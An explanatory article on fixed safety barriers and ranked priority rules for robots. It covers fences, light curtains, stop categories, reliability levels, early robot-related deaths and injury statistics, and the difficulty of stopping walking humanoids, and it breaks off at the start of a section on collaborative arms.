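# Fixed limits and ranked rules as safety barriers for robots

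## What a static safety barrier is and how it works

A static safety barrier is a safeguard on a machine whose limits and priorities engineers fix before the machine runs. Nothing the machine later learns, or the people around it do, changes them. Examples include the fence around a welding robot, the red stop button on the robot's control panel, and a fixed ceiling on the speed of its arm. *Challenges in the Safety-Security Co-Assurance of Collaborative Industrial Robots* (Gleirscher, Johnson and colleagues, 2020) traces the literature on accidents between robots and workers back to the mid-1970s, and many of the safeguards now in use grew out of experience with those accidents.

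*Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) describes the order of preference for safety measures in ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machines. Designers first try to remove the hazard itself, for instance by changing the machine's layout. They then add protective devices against the danger that remains, and most barriers belong to this second step. Warnings, training and protective equipment come last because they are the least effective.

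Most barriers have four parts: a measured quantity, such as distance, speed or force; a threshold, which is the fixed value at which the barrier acts; an action, usually a stop; and priority over the ordinary controller (the part of the machine that works out how to do the job). Because of this priority, the barrier's command overrides the controller's whenever the two differ.

A light curtain is a static safety barrier with a sensor, a threshold, an action and priority over the controller. A row of light beams crosses the opening of a robot cell, and receivers on the far side detect whether each beam arrives. The threshold is one broken beam, and the action is to cut power to the motors. The barrier has priority because the switch that cuts the power sits between the controller and the motors, and no command from the controller can close it again.

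### Physical and informational barriers

A physical barrier directly blocks or absorbs motion or energy. A fence blocks motion, as does a bollard in front of a shop window. A mechanical end stop is a block of steel that a joint hits at the end of its travel. Padding on a robot's arm absorbs part of a blow. These devices have no sensors or code. An end stop's threshold is the place where someone bolted the steel, and the stop takes priority over the controller because it physically blocks the joint.

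An informational barrier acts through signals or code. Examples include light curtains (the beam that reopens a lift door is an everyday version), speed limits in a robot's software, and virtual fences, which are boundaries that exist only as coordinates in a program. Each depends on a chain of parts, from a sensor through some logic to a switch or brake, and a fault anywhere in the chain can disable the barrier.

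Gleirscher and colleagues make almost the same distinction, sorting robot safety measures into "intrinsic" ones, which need no control equipment, and "functional" ones, which do. Many installations use both. A fence keeps people out, and an interlock stops the robot when somebody opens the fence's gate. Light components and flexible surfaces soften a collision, while force-sensing control limits how hard the arm pushes.

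*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) proposes a "logical barrier", a software restriction on where a robot that makes its own decisions may move, to complement the wall or cage around it. (Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying what a system should do and checking that it does so.) The software stops the robot before it reaches the physical barrier, which remains in case the software fails. Engineers can put the logical barrier in the same place as the wall or set it back a little to give the robot room to slow down.

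That setback must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. A robot moving at speed *v* travels *vt* during the time *t* that the barrier takes to react, then *v*²/2*a* while braking at a deceleration *a*. As an illustration, a mobile robot might have a top speed of 2 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking deceleration of 4 metres per second squared. It would travel 0.2 metres before braking and 0.5 metres while braking, so the logical barrier should stand at least 0.7 metres inside the wall. At half the speed, it would need less than 0.23 metres. But designers have to set a static barrier for the top speed, so the robot loses the full 0.7 metres of floor even when it moves slowly.

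Luckcuck describes two ways to build a logical barrier and would combine them. The first is a monitor, a separate program that watches the robot's behaviour while it runs and intervenes at the boundary. The second is to write the restriction into the part of the robot that makes decisions, then prove mathematically that this part never chooses to cross the boundary. The proof is possible only if engineers can inspect the decision-making, and it covers only choices, so the robot may still cross the boundary by accident. The monitor catches accidents too, and it works with any kind of decision-making, provided that it can observe the robot and override it.

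### Priority rules in one control cycle

A priority rule determines in advance which command takes precedence when two conflict. Machine controllers repeat the same steps many times a second. A ranked set of priority rules can be very short. The following pseudocode puts the stop button first, then the presence of a person, then a speed limit, and the task last. Its numbers are again illustrative.

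```
every 10 milliseconds, read the sensors and the task command, then:
    if the stop button is down:        send STOP
    else if a person is in the zone:   send STOP
    else if task speed > 250 mm/s:     send the task command, slowed to 250 mm/s
    else:                              send the task command
```

Suppose that in one cycle the controller commands the arm to carry a part to the left at 400 millimetres per second, the stop button is not pressed, and a worker has just stepped into the zone. The program tests the button first, then moves to the next line, where it detects the worker. It sends STOP and skips the remaining lines, so the controller's command never reaches the motors. If the zone had been empty, the program would have gone on to the speed test, which would have slowed the arm to 250 millimetres per second on the same path.

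The first two lines both end in a stop, which is called an emergency stop if a person triggers it and a protective stop if a safety function triggers it automatically. Stops also differ in whether the motors keep their power while braking, which matters most for the emergency stop. Under the EU's Machinery Directive, as Lundteigen summarises it, the operating mode that someone has selected overrides every other mode except the emergency stop, which ranks highest.

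The pseudocode leaves out a rule for restarting, which a real barrier must have. Without one, the arm would start moving again in the first cycle after the worker left the zone, or after a sensor briefly failed to detect him. Designers therefore specify the restart conditions together with the stop. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German Social Accident Insurance to the main international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, lists what a designer must now write down for each safety function. The list includes the event that triggers the function, the reaction, the time allowed between the two, the operating modes in which the function is active, and which function takes priority when two require conflicting responses. Where a person has to press a reset button, the machine must respond only to a change in the button's signal, so that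 a button taped down will not restart it.

Programmers can also remove the barrier's priority by accident. In its handbook on the standard, IFA (2017), the same insurers' institute for occupational safety, forbids linking ordinary and safety-related signals by a logical OR. For example, a motor might turn whenever it receives a "run" signal. If the programmer joins the controller's signal and the barrier's signal by OR, either one alone can start the motor, so the controller can keep it turning after the barrier has withdrawn its signal. If the programmer joins them by AND instead, the motor needs both to run. Ranking a robot's rules is much harder when they are general instructions that can contradict one another.

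### Safe states and separate channels

A barrier puts the machine into a safe state, which is a condition its designers presume to be harmless. For most factory machines, the safe state is standstill. In a fail-safe design, faults also lead to the safe state. Engineers usually achieve this by making the machine need energy or a signal to run, which IFA calls the de-energization principle. For example, a spring clamps the brake unless electric current holds it open. Current also flows through the stop button's circuit during normal operation, so a severed wire has the same effect as a pressed button. The Machinery Directive applies this principle to radio remote controls, requiring the machine to stop automatically when it does not receive the correct signal.

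However, standstill without power is not always harmless, so engineers have to work out which condition is safe for each machine. An arm holding a load in the air may drop it when the power fails. For such machines, IFA's handbook calls for extra parts, such as a mechanical brake or a non-return valve that keeps the fluid in a hydraulic cylinder. In the handbook's example of a paper-cutting guillotine, stopping the blade would leave a trapped person trapped, so springs have to drive the knife and the clamping bar back up. A spring may also fail to move a hydraulic valve that has stayed in one position for a long time, because fine dirt settles in the valve's gaps and can make it stick. IFA therefore recommends springs with force to spare and regular test movements, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

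The barrier should also run on its own channel, which Lundteigen describes as a complete path that carries out the safety function independently, from the sensor through the logic to the device that stops the machine. If the barrier shared a processor with the controller without protection, a controller that froze or ran late would freeze or delay the barrier too, possibly while the robot was misbehaving. Designers who build the barrier into the machine's main control system must therefore show that ordinary functions can neither block nor delay it, in normal operation or after a fault. The most thorough solution is two separate control computers with separately written programs. To save money, many firms use a single computer with a certified safety section, which IFA accepts if the ordinary program cannot overwrite any safety-related value.

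For higher risks, designers also double the safety channel. For example, the contacts of an ordinary relay can weld together after many operations, and the motor then keeps running when somebody presses stop. With two relays in series, either one can cut the power. A second channel helps less against a cause that affects both at once, such as IFA's example of a power supply surge that disables two standard controllers together.

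Current proposals for AI-directed machines use the same separation. *Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) proposes a physical safety layer next to the motors, where simple circuits would limit thrust and clamp movement whatever the language models and planners above them produce. The paper presents a design without a prototype or measurements, so it is evidence only of how engineers think the problem should be divided up.

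### How reliable a barrier has to be

A barrier is a machine and can fail. ISO 13849-1, which DGUV and IFA explain, grades safety functions by how often they may fail. IFA reports that 90 per cent of the 715 respondents to an international survey in 2012 and 2013 used the standard. It defines five performance levels, from a (the least reliable) to e (the most reliable), and each covers a range of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the barrier unable to act when needed.

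| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average running time per dangerous failure |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 1 in 1,000,000 to 3 in 1,000,000 | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 1 in 100,000,000 to 1 in 10,000,000 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

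The last column is calculated for a machine that runs day and night, 8,760 hours a year. At the weak end of level d, for example, a barrier fails dangerously just under once per million hours on average, or about once in 114 years. A company with a thousand such robots should expect almost nine dangerous failures a year, or about one a year if the barriers are at the strong end of the band. Over 20 years, the service life that the standard normally assumes, a single robot's barrier has about a 16 per cent chance of failing dangerously at the weak end and a little under 2 per cent at the strong end.

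The chance of injury is lower than these figures because somebody also has to be in danger while the barrier is out of action, and many designs test themselves often enough to find the fault first. The standard takes exposure into account when it sets the level a barrier must reach. According to IFA's summary, designers consider whether the injury could be irreversible, whether people are in the danger zone often or for long (for instance, more than once every 15 minutes), and whether they could still get out of the way.

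The failure rate covers only parts that wear out or break at random. It does not cover what engineers call systematic failures, such as a threshold set too high, a hazard nobody thought of or a mistake in the program. The standard deals with these through rules on design, documentation and testing, and IFA warns that the best failure figures are worth nothing if the designers have overlooked something fundamental. A barrier can therefore meet level d in full, do exactly what its specification demands, and still fail to prevent an injury.

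### Why engineers keep barriers simple

Engineers like these devices partly because they have few parts and therefore fewer ways to fail, which a designer can list and examine one by one. A typical safety function consists of a sensor, some logic and a switch, in one or two channels. IFA, which has experience with industrial controls going back to 1985, finds that systems with more than two channels are extremely rare in machine construction.

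The timing is also predictable. The pseudocode above runs the same few comparisons in every cycle, so an engineer can state the longest time they will take and use it to decide how far from the robot to place a light curtain. Borghoff and colleagues consider the lack of such a bound a central weakness of today's AI software, where messages between components may arrive late or out of order.

A technician can also test the logic completely in a few minutes. The pseudocode depends on three yes-or-no facts (button down, person present, speed above the ceiling), which combine in eight ways. Six of the eight must produce a stop, one must produce a slower movement, and one must let the command through unchanged. Nobody can test a controller that takes camera images as input this completely, because there are far too many possible images.

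The main argument for using the barrier with learning machines is that its designers do not need to trust the controller, or even understand it. The speed ceiling applies to the controller's output command, regardless of how the controller produced it. Luckcuck argues more generally that a monitor is usually simpler than the system it monitors, and that engineers can verify the monitor's specification separately.

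Each of these advantages has a drawback. A monitor takes up memory and processor time, and a badly built one could slow the robot's responses. The test of eight cases is complete only because a sensor has already reduced the scene to a yes or a no. If the value for "person in the zone" comes from a camera and an image classifier, the hard problem is classifying the image correctly, and the four rules are only as good as the classifier's answer. Fixed limits also often stop the machine when nobody is in danger, and workers who find this tiresome look for ways around the barrier. This problem is common enough that the 2023 edition of the standard requires designers to reduce people's motives for defeating a safeguard.

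### Learned controllers

A learned controller gets its behaviour from training on data or from trial and error, rather than from hand-written rules. OSHwiki, the encyclopedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, notes that some robots designed to work beside people still run on conventional deterministic programs, while others increasingly use machine learning and computer vision. According to Luckcuck, learned components may fit their training data so closely that they do badly in the real world, or they may meet a rare event that the data did not contain. Where training rewards the wrong thing, they may also find unsafe behaviour that earns the reward. He advises engineers to keep such components away from direct control of the motors and to put a checking device behind them. A shield, which blocks or replaces unsafe commands, is one such device.

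The software chapter of the 2023 edition of the safety standard ISO 13849-1 contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, according to DGUV. A new EU Machinery Regulation, which manufacturers must meet from 20 January 2027, does address AI, autonomous machines and collaboration between people and robots.

A fixed barrier works independently of the controller, which is a strong reason to put one around a machine that nobody fully understands. But that independence also means the barrier acts on very little information. Gleirscher and colleagues observe that the tool or the process often threatens people more than the robot does. A speed limit of 250 millimetres per second stays the same whether the gripper holds a sponge or a knife. A robot with a learned controller, working within reach of people, may need a context-aware safeguard whose limits depend on the objects, the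 people and the task in the scene. Or a fixed barrier may be enough, provided its designers measure the right quantity, set the right threshold and choose a safe state that really is safe.

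## The emergency stop on a fenced arm and on a walking humanoid

A typical factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor inside a fence. Its safe state is standstill, and opening the gate, breaking a light beam or pressing a stop button will stop it. Factories have used this arrangement for more than forty years, long enough to build up an accident record. A humanoid robot walks on two legs and falls over when its motors lose power, so it cannot use the same stop without changes.

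### The fenced cell

The fence is a physical barrier around the area the arm can reach. Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin investigated an early robot-related death for the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). In *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (1986), they warn that ropes, railings and painted lines do not keep people out, and suggest a six-foot (1.8-metre) chain-link fence with an interlocked gate for the more dangerous robots.

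The interlock is a switch that breaks an electrical circuit when the gate opens. A light curtain covers openings where parts pass in and out of the cell all day, because a gate would be in the way. Stop buttons sit outside the fence and on the teach pendant, the hand-held unit a programmer uses to move the arm.

A person can walk through a light curtain, so the arm must stop before they can reach it. If the arm takes half a second to stop and the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the curtain must stand at least 0.8 metres outside the arm's reach, plus a margin for a hand that slips between two beams before it breaks one.

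The gate's interlock gives less information than the light curtain. It registers only the gate's position, so it cannot detect a person who enters the cell another way or is still inside when someone closes the gate.

### Three ways to stop an arm

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. In a category 0 stop, the safety circuit cuts power to the motors at once, and brakes and friction bring the machine to rest. In a category 1 stop, the motors slow the machine under control, and the circuit then cuts their power. A category 2 stop also slows the machine under control but leaves the power on at standstill.

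Category 0 relies on the fewest parts, but it strains the brakes, and the arm may leave its programmed path as it comes to rest. Category 1 usually keeps the arm on its path but depends on the motor electronics for a fraction of a second longer. Category 2 suits short interruptions because the arm can resume immediately, but a fault in the electronics could set it moving again, so a monitor must check that it stays still. The standard allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop.

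With a category 1 stop, the sequence after somebody opens the gate might run as follows. The times are illustrative.

1. At 0 seconds the gate moves and two separate contacts in the interlock switch open.
2. By 0.05 seconds the safety controller has registered that at least one of the two circuits is dead, and it orders a stop.
3. From 0.05 to 0.45 seconds the motors brake the arm along its programmed path.
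4. At 0.5 seconds a timer cuts power to the motors, whether or not the braking has worked. Springs clamp the brakes shut.

If the tip of the arm is moving at 2 metres per second, it travels 0.1 metres before braking begins and another 0.4 metres while braking. Where the gate is so close to the arm that a half-second stop is too slow, designers fit a bolt that keeps the gate locked until the arm has stopped. To restart the arm, a worker shuts the gate, presses the reset button outside the fence, where the whole cell is visible, and then gives a separate start command.

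### Three early deaths

No barrier separated Robert Williams, the first person known to have died in a robot accident, from the machine that killed him. On 25 January 1979, the automated inventory system at a Ford plant in Michigan was giving trouble, so Williams, 25, went to fetch parts by hand. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) recounts that he climbed to the third level of the storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind. The machine kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour (Layne, 2023, *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*). A jury ordered the manufacturer to pay his family $10 million. The family had claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise (Computer History Museum, *What Happened on January 25th*).

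At Kenji Urada's plant in Japan, unhooking the safety fence cut the robot's power. In 1981 Urada, a maintenance worker, climbed over the fence to repair an arm, and in Posch's account he then accidentally started it and it crushed him. The interlock did not cut the power because the fence was still hooked. His colleagues did not know how to switch the robot off, although they only had to open the fence.

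In the 1984 accident that Sanderson and colleagues investigated, the barrier around the robot had two gaps. The plant made die castings, metal parts formed in a mould under pressure, and had bought a used robot to lift them out of the machine. Two horizontal rails with an interlocked gate ran around the cell, but there was an opening 32 inches (81 centimetres) wide beside the gate and another of 19 inches (48 centimetres) at the other end of the railing. The company had also put up a steel "safety pole" inside the cell to block the arm if it moved erratically.

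On 21 July an operator with 15 years' experience entered the cell while the robot was running, probably to blow scrap metal off the floor with an air hose. The rear end of the robot swung round and pinned him against the pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest. The operator of the next machine could not see into the cell and went to look only after hearing the hose hiss for 10 to 15 minutes. Several attempts to move the robot with its teach pendant failed. The director of manufacturing then freed the man using a pendant from another robot. He died five days later.

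Sanderson and colleagues think that the man's behaviour may have been the major factor. Three weeks earlier, he had finished a week-long training course that taught him not to enter a running cell. Their view seems a little hard on him. They also report that neither he nor the management had noticed the pinch point between the pole and the back of the robot, and the company had created that pinch point by adding a safeguard.

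A standstill is supposed to be the safe state, but the stalled robot was still crushing him. As with the paper guillotine in IFA's handbook, a trapped person needs the machine to move back. Sanderson and colleagues suggest software that reverses the movement when the arm meets an obstruction, and say one American manufacturer had already developed it. They advise against safety poles altogether. The company replaced its rails with a fence that closed the gaps.

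Four deaths in Japan described in the same paper, one of them probably Urada's, follow a similar pattern. Experienced workers entered the cell to fix a problem, and the robot hit them from behind and crushed them against other equipment. In one case, a man restarted the robot before he was clear of it. In another, a worker started a welding robot without knowing that a colleague was still inside. Putting the reset button outside the cell, where the person pressing it has a clear view of the inside, helps prevent both mistakes.

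### Deaths and injuries in official records

Layne searched the US census of fatal occupational injuries, which covers all 50 states, for terms such as "robot", "cobot" and "laser guided", then read each description to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Of these, 34 involved a stationary robot, and in 32 the description mentioned that the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power.

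Layne believes that his search missed some cases. Business Insurance's *Robot safety works both ways* reports an earlier NIOSH count of 61 deaths over a shorter period, from 1992 to 2015. Both counts are small, and they probably differ because they used different definitions of a robot, for which there is still no agreed definition.

Deaths in Layne's data hardly changed over time, at seven to nine in each period of five or six years. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 in 1993 to 400,000 in 2017. If American factories followed a similar trend, the risk per robot fell considerably. But Layne had no figures for how many robots were in use or how many people worked near them, so this is a guess.

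Injuries are far more common than deaths. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, used the records of a state insurer that covers about two-thirds of Ohio's workers. Three reviewers read 2,399 claims found by a keyword search and accepted 1,076 as robot-related. About 85 per cent of these involved only medical treatment or at most seven days off work, and one involved a death. The yearly number of robot-related claims fell by 51 per cent over the period. The researchers suggest that newer robot safety standards contributed, which is plausible, but the effect of standards cannot be separated from that of other changes in Ohio's factories using claims alone.

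The Ohio data provide only limited evidence about fences. The robot was in a cage in 150 claims and uncaged in 336, and in the other 590 the description didn't have enough detail to tell. Nobody knows how many caged and uncaged robots Ohio had, so the ratio of claims does not measure how well cages protect people. The category is also very broad. A fifth of the claims were for overexertion and similar strains, such as from lifting robot parts, which no fence or stop button would prevent.

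Suresh and colleagues cite 77 robot incidents involving severe injuries that US employers reported to the federal safety regulator, OSHA, between 2015 and 2022. Sanders and colleagues, who analysed these reports in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, recommend guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single limb, and measures against finger amputations in particular. A gate interlock does not protect against such injuries, because the gate can be shut while a hand is in the machine.

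The largest set of accidents with information on the task comes from South Korea. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) uses labour ministry statistics and investigation reports to compile 369 accidents from 2009 to 2019 in which a robot injured an operator. In 52 per cent the robot caught or crushed part of the body, and in 36 per cent it struck the person. Hands and fingers were injured most often, at 31 per cent.

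### How many accidents happen during maintenance

The table sets the Korean and American figures beside an older Swedish series that Sanderson and colleagues cite.

| Records | Cases | Maintenance, repair, programming or set-up | Other circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, injuries, published 1984 | 36 | 15 (42%) | 14 in normal operation, 7 unspecified |
| United States, deaths, 1992–2017 | 41 | at least 24 (59%), maintenance only | at most 17 |
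| South Korea, injuries, 2009–2019 | 369 | 54% (43% maintenance, 11% installation or preparation) | 46% in operation |

The American share is a minimum because Layne could count maintenance only where the description mentioned it. As descriptions became longer and more detailed, the share rose too, from 42 per cent of deaths in 1992–2004 to 73 per cent in 2005–2017. The later figure may well be more accurate, although it is based on only 22 deaths.

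Much of this "maintenance" consists of small jobs. Seventeen of the 24 American descriptions gave the type of work, and in 12 of those it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or looking for a fault. The Korean accidents "in operation" were similar. Lee and colleagues say they happened during abnormal jobs, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the robot properly, or checking whether the products were in good order. So maintenance and operation overlap, and in most of these accidents somebody had probably gone in to deal with a problem.

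The number of accidents that followed a bypassed interlock is much harder to establish, because neither Layne's study nor the Ohio study has a category for them. Only a quarter of Layne's descriptions mention a cell, cage or light curtain. Sanderson and colleagues report that unauthorised entry was an important factor in a set of 18 Japanese accidents from the 1970s, but entering without permission does not always involve defeating a safeguard. The man who died in 1984, for example, may have walked through the gap.

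### The barrier or the people

Lee and colleagues attribute 237 of the 369 Korean accidents, or 64 per cent, directly to unsafe behaviour. Some of these may also be failures of the barriers, because the category includes going into dangerous places and the unexpected operation of the robot by somebody else, both of which barriers exist to prevent. When a worker walks into a running cell, one investigator may correctly record a careless worker and another an inadequate fence.

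During maintenance the fence often cannot protect the worker, who is inside it with the robot. At one workplace that Lee and colleagues examined, the operator worked inside the physical barriers while installing and testing a robot for turning over glass panels. The company's risk assessment listed 33 hazards there, all of which concerned machinery, electricity, posture or the surroundings, and none of which concerned what the operator might be tempted to do.

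The usual safeguard for work inside the fence is lockout. The worker switches off the main supply and hangs a personal padlock on the switch, so that nobody can restore power until the worker has come out and removed it. According to Layne, the most effective way to prevent accidents with traditional robots is to comply with the guarded area and, during non-routine work, to shut the robot down completely and lock it out. Like a fence, a padlock is a static barrier, but it protects nobody until someone uses it. A worker who has to clear a jam several times a shift may skip lockout because shutting down and restarting takes several minutes, while the work inside takes only half a minute.

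Some jobs, such as programming a new movement, also need the power on. For these, robots have a slow manual mode in which the arm moves only while the programmer holds a switch on the pendant in its middle position. The arm stops if the programmer lets go of the switch or clenches it in fright.

The accident record counts partly against the barriers. It contains little evidence that fences fail to protect people who stay outside them, although nobody records the accidents that fences prevent. But designers built cells for uninterrupted production and relied on rules and training to protect workers who clear jams, clean or look for faults. ISO 12100 ranks rules and training as the least effective kind of protection.

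The remedies are also mostly fixed barriers. Designers can close the gaps, move the places where parts jam to the edge of the cell, make lockout quick, and add sensors that detect a person inside however they got in. In the mid-1980s NIOSH was sponsoring such a system, with a light curtain, a pressure-sensitive mat and an ultrasonic sensor. It would probably have detected Urada, who was inside while the fence was still hooked. None of these remedies has to learn or interpret the scene. However, most of the deaths in Layne's data involved traditional robots, so the data can't show what safeguards learning robots need.

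### Why a walking robot falls when it stops

An arm bolted to the floor is statically stable, meaning that it stays upright without any control. Once its brakes have clamped, it holds its position indefinitely. A table is also statically stable, because its centre of mass lies above the area between its legs.

A walking robot is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only by constantly correcting its balance. For much of each step, its centre of mass is not above the foot on the ground, and it avoids falling by putting the other foot down in time. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "actively controlled stability" for a robot that needs active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power.

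A walking humanoid can fall even if its joints have brakes. If the brakes clamp in the middle of a step, the robot is locked in position on one foot and topples in one piece. If the joints go slack instead, it crumples. With its joints locked, the robot stays up only if it happens to have both feet flat and its weight well within the area they span.

The fall can be serious. The heaviest humanoids weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kilograms), according to Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans*, a 2026 report from the Wall Street Journal. A humanoid can be roughly modelled as a uniform rod, 1.7 metres tall with a mass of 80 kilograms, that tips over about its feet. Its centre of mass starts 0.85 metres above the floor, so the fall releases *mgh* = 80 × 9.81 × 0.85, or about 670 joules. The top of the rod hits the floor at √(3*gL*), where *L* is its length, or about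 7 metres per second. From a lean of 2 degrees, the fall takes roughly a second and a half. A real robot bends at the knees and hips, so these figures indicate only the scale of the hazard.

A limit on walking speed does very little to reduce the danger of a fall. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027 and recommend a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026). At that speed, the 80-kilogram robot has a kinetic energy of 10 joules. If it falls, even from a standstill, it releases more than sixty times as much. The speed limit only addresses the risk of the robot walking into somebody, so another barrier has to protect people from falls.

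The balance controller also cannot pause while a safety system selects a response. In the rod model, an uncorrected lean grows about 2.7-fold every third of a second. The Chinese standards require the robot to recalculate its whole-body movement at least every 20 milliseconds, in which time the lean grows by about 6 per cent. The robot can probably still recover if it misses a few of these cycles, but it may not if it misses half a second of them.

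### Stopping without falling

On a walking humanoid, a category 0 stop effectively drops the robot. A category 2 stop leaves it standing, with the motors still powered and the balance controller able to take a step if needed. That may be the best response when someone has merely come too close, but it is a poor response to a malfunctioning controller, and the standard does not accept it as an emergency stop.

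A category 1 stop looks the most promising. The robot would sit or kneel under control and lose power once it could no longer fall. But the control phase is much more demanding than on a fixed arm. It might last a second or two, during which the robot keeps moving, possibly beside the person who pressed the button. It also needs working sensors, joints and balance software, and a fault in any of these may be the reason for the stop.

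An emergency stop is attractive largely because it works independently of the robot's controller. A humanoid's stop loses this independence, because it needs a controller good enough to lower the robot gently. If the balance controller is learned, the stop depends on the kind of component it was meant to guard against. Designers could add a separate, simpler controller just for sitting down, with its own power supply and sensors, but it would have to work from any posture the robot might be in when the stop is triggered.

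Manufacturers have proposed several ways around the problem. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged humanoid called 4NE1 that weighs 176 pounds (80 kilograms). Its founder told Mint that if the robot detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee, it tries to recover its balance and, failing that, collapses onto itself like a building in a demolition. This would keep the fall within a smaller area but would not remove its energy, and a person holding the other end of a box would still be too close. The founder described the design without giving test results.

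Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate puts its robot's arms on a wheeled base that also holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low, and one of its founders says that the robot will not fall. A wide, heavy base makes ordinary power cuts harmless, but the robot can still tip if it brakes too hard. With the centre of mass 0.4 metres up and 0.3 metres behind the front edge of the base, the deceleration limit is *g* × 0.3/0.4, or about 7.4 metres per second squared. Long arms reaching forward with a load lower that limit because they move the centre of mass up and outwards. Wheels alone are not enough, since a robot that balances on two wheels falls when its power is cut, just as a walking one does.

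The third approach is to keep people away. Agility, an American manufacturer, has humanoids working at an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage. The distance between the robot and people would have to be at least the robot's height plus the ground it covers while stumbling. For a robot 1.7 metres tall that staggers for one second at 1 metre per second, this is 2.7 metres in every direction. A cage of that size makes the fall harmless to people, but it defeats the main reason for building a humanoid, which is to work in spaces laid out for humans.

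Some suppliers would rather reduce the number of stops. Nvidia, the chip designer, has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and otherwise lets it carry on. An Nvidia director told Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" have to exchange information often. Traditional machines keep the safety channel separate, but that may not be possible for a machine that has to choose how to stop. Published failure rates would strengthen the case for Nvidia's approach.

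Whatever the method, engineers need to know what happens when the stop comes at an awkward moment. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes the general point that stopping partway through a physical action can create a new risk. The article recommends interrupting a task at random points by withdrawing the robot's permission to act, then comparing the result with a previously approved exit plan. For a humanoid, this would mean triggering the stop hundreds of times, at different phases of the step, on slopes, and with and without a load. This test suits a static barrier well because the required outcome is always the same. However, it can never cover every posture, whereas a technician can test all eight cases of a simple stop program.

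### ISO 25785-1 and the incidents so far

No international safety standard yet specifically covers robots that fall when they lose power. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies from 2021 to 2025 and found that safety standards were lagging behind the technology. ISO is developing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability. It covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled machines, with or without arms. Carole Franklin of the Association for Advancing Automation, an American trade body, told ZDNet Korea in February 2026 that the committee defined the group by its stability because manufacturers cannot agree on what a humanoid is.

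ISO approved the project in May 2025. More than 120 experts from 17 countries take part, and by February 2026 they had met in Boston, Barcelona and Seoul. The text was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/WD 25785-1*, and ISO now lists it as a committee draft under review. Franklin expects publication around May 2028, 36 months after approval, which she calls fast for a standard. The German standards body DIN lists a parallel European version, begun in January 2026.

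ISO 25785-1 applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It does not cover robots that a person steers continuously by remote control, or dangerous loads such as molten metal or acids. Part 1 covers only the robot itself. Part 2 will set requirements for installing robots in a particular application, the stage at which much of a fenced arm's safety is decided. Until 2028, companies have to assemble their own safety case from standards for other machines, such as driverless industrial trucks and service robots.

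Little harm from humanoids has been documented so far. Manufacturers told Mint that they knew of no one seriously injured or killed by a humanoid. They have an interest in saying so, but the accident studies above, whose data end in 2022 at the latest, include no such case. The absence of serious injuries is weak evidence of safety while so few humanoids work near people and some work in cages.

Videos of two incidents spread widely. In one, a humanoid danced out of control at a restaurant, and in the other, a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. Mint gives no technical cause for either, so it is unclear whether a stop failed, came too late or was missing. In both, the danger came from moving limbs rather than a fall, so a prompt category 2 stop might have been enough. ISO 25785-1 would not have applied to either robot, because both were performing among the public.

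## The collaborative arm: fixed limits on distance, speed and force

A collaborative arm works beside people without a fence. Instead, its designers limit how close it may come to a person while moving, how fast it may move and how hard it may press on somebody it touches. These limits are static safety barriers, like a fence, but they are mostly informational rather than physical.

ISO published detailed rules for such arms in February 2016, in a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066. It supplements ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) lists the four ways of sharing a workspace that the specification covers:

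- **Safety-related stop:** the arm stands still while a person is in the shared space.
- **Hand guiding:** a person steers the arm by hand.
- **Speed and separation monitoring:** the arm slows down or stops to keep a minimum distance from people.
- **Power and force limiting:** the arm may touch people, provided that the force and pressure stay below fixed limits.

Speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting, do the most to replace the fence because they let the arm keep working while somebody is near.

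A new edition of ISO 10218 came out in February 2025. It incorporates the requirements for collaborative work from ISO/TS 15066, according to RoboticsTomorrow's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025). But ISO (2025) still describes the new edition as a complement to ISO/TS 15066, and Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that ISO/TS 15066 will eventually become a separate standard. According to the same article, the new edition requires more than 20 safety functions, while the 2011 edition required only a few.

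The new edition also replaces the term "collaborative robot" with "collaborative application", according to IDEC, a supplier of industrial controls. The change makes sense because the danger depends on the tool and the load as well as the arm. The standard does not cover hazards in places open to the public or non-working adults, so its limits apply to workers in factories and similar places.

### Keeping a distance

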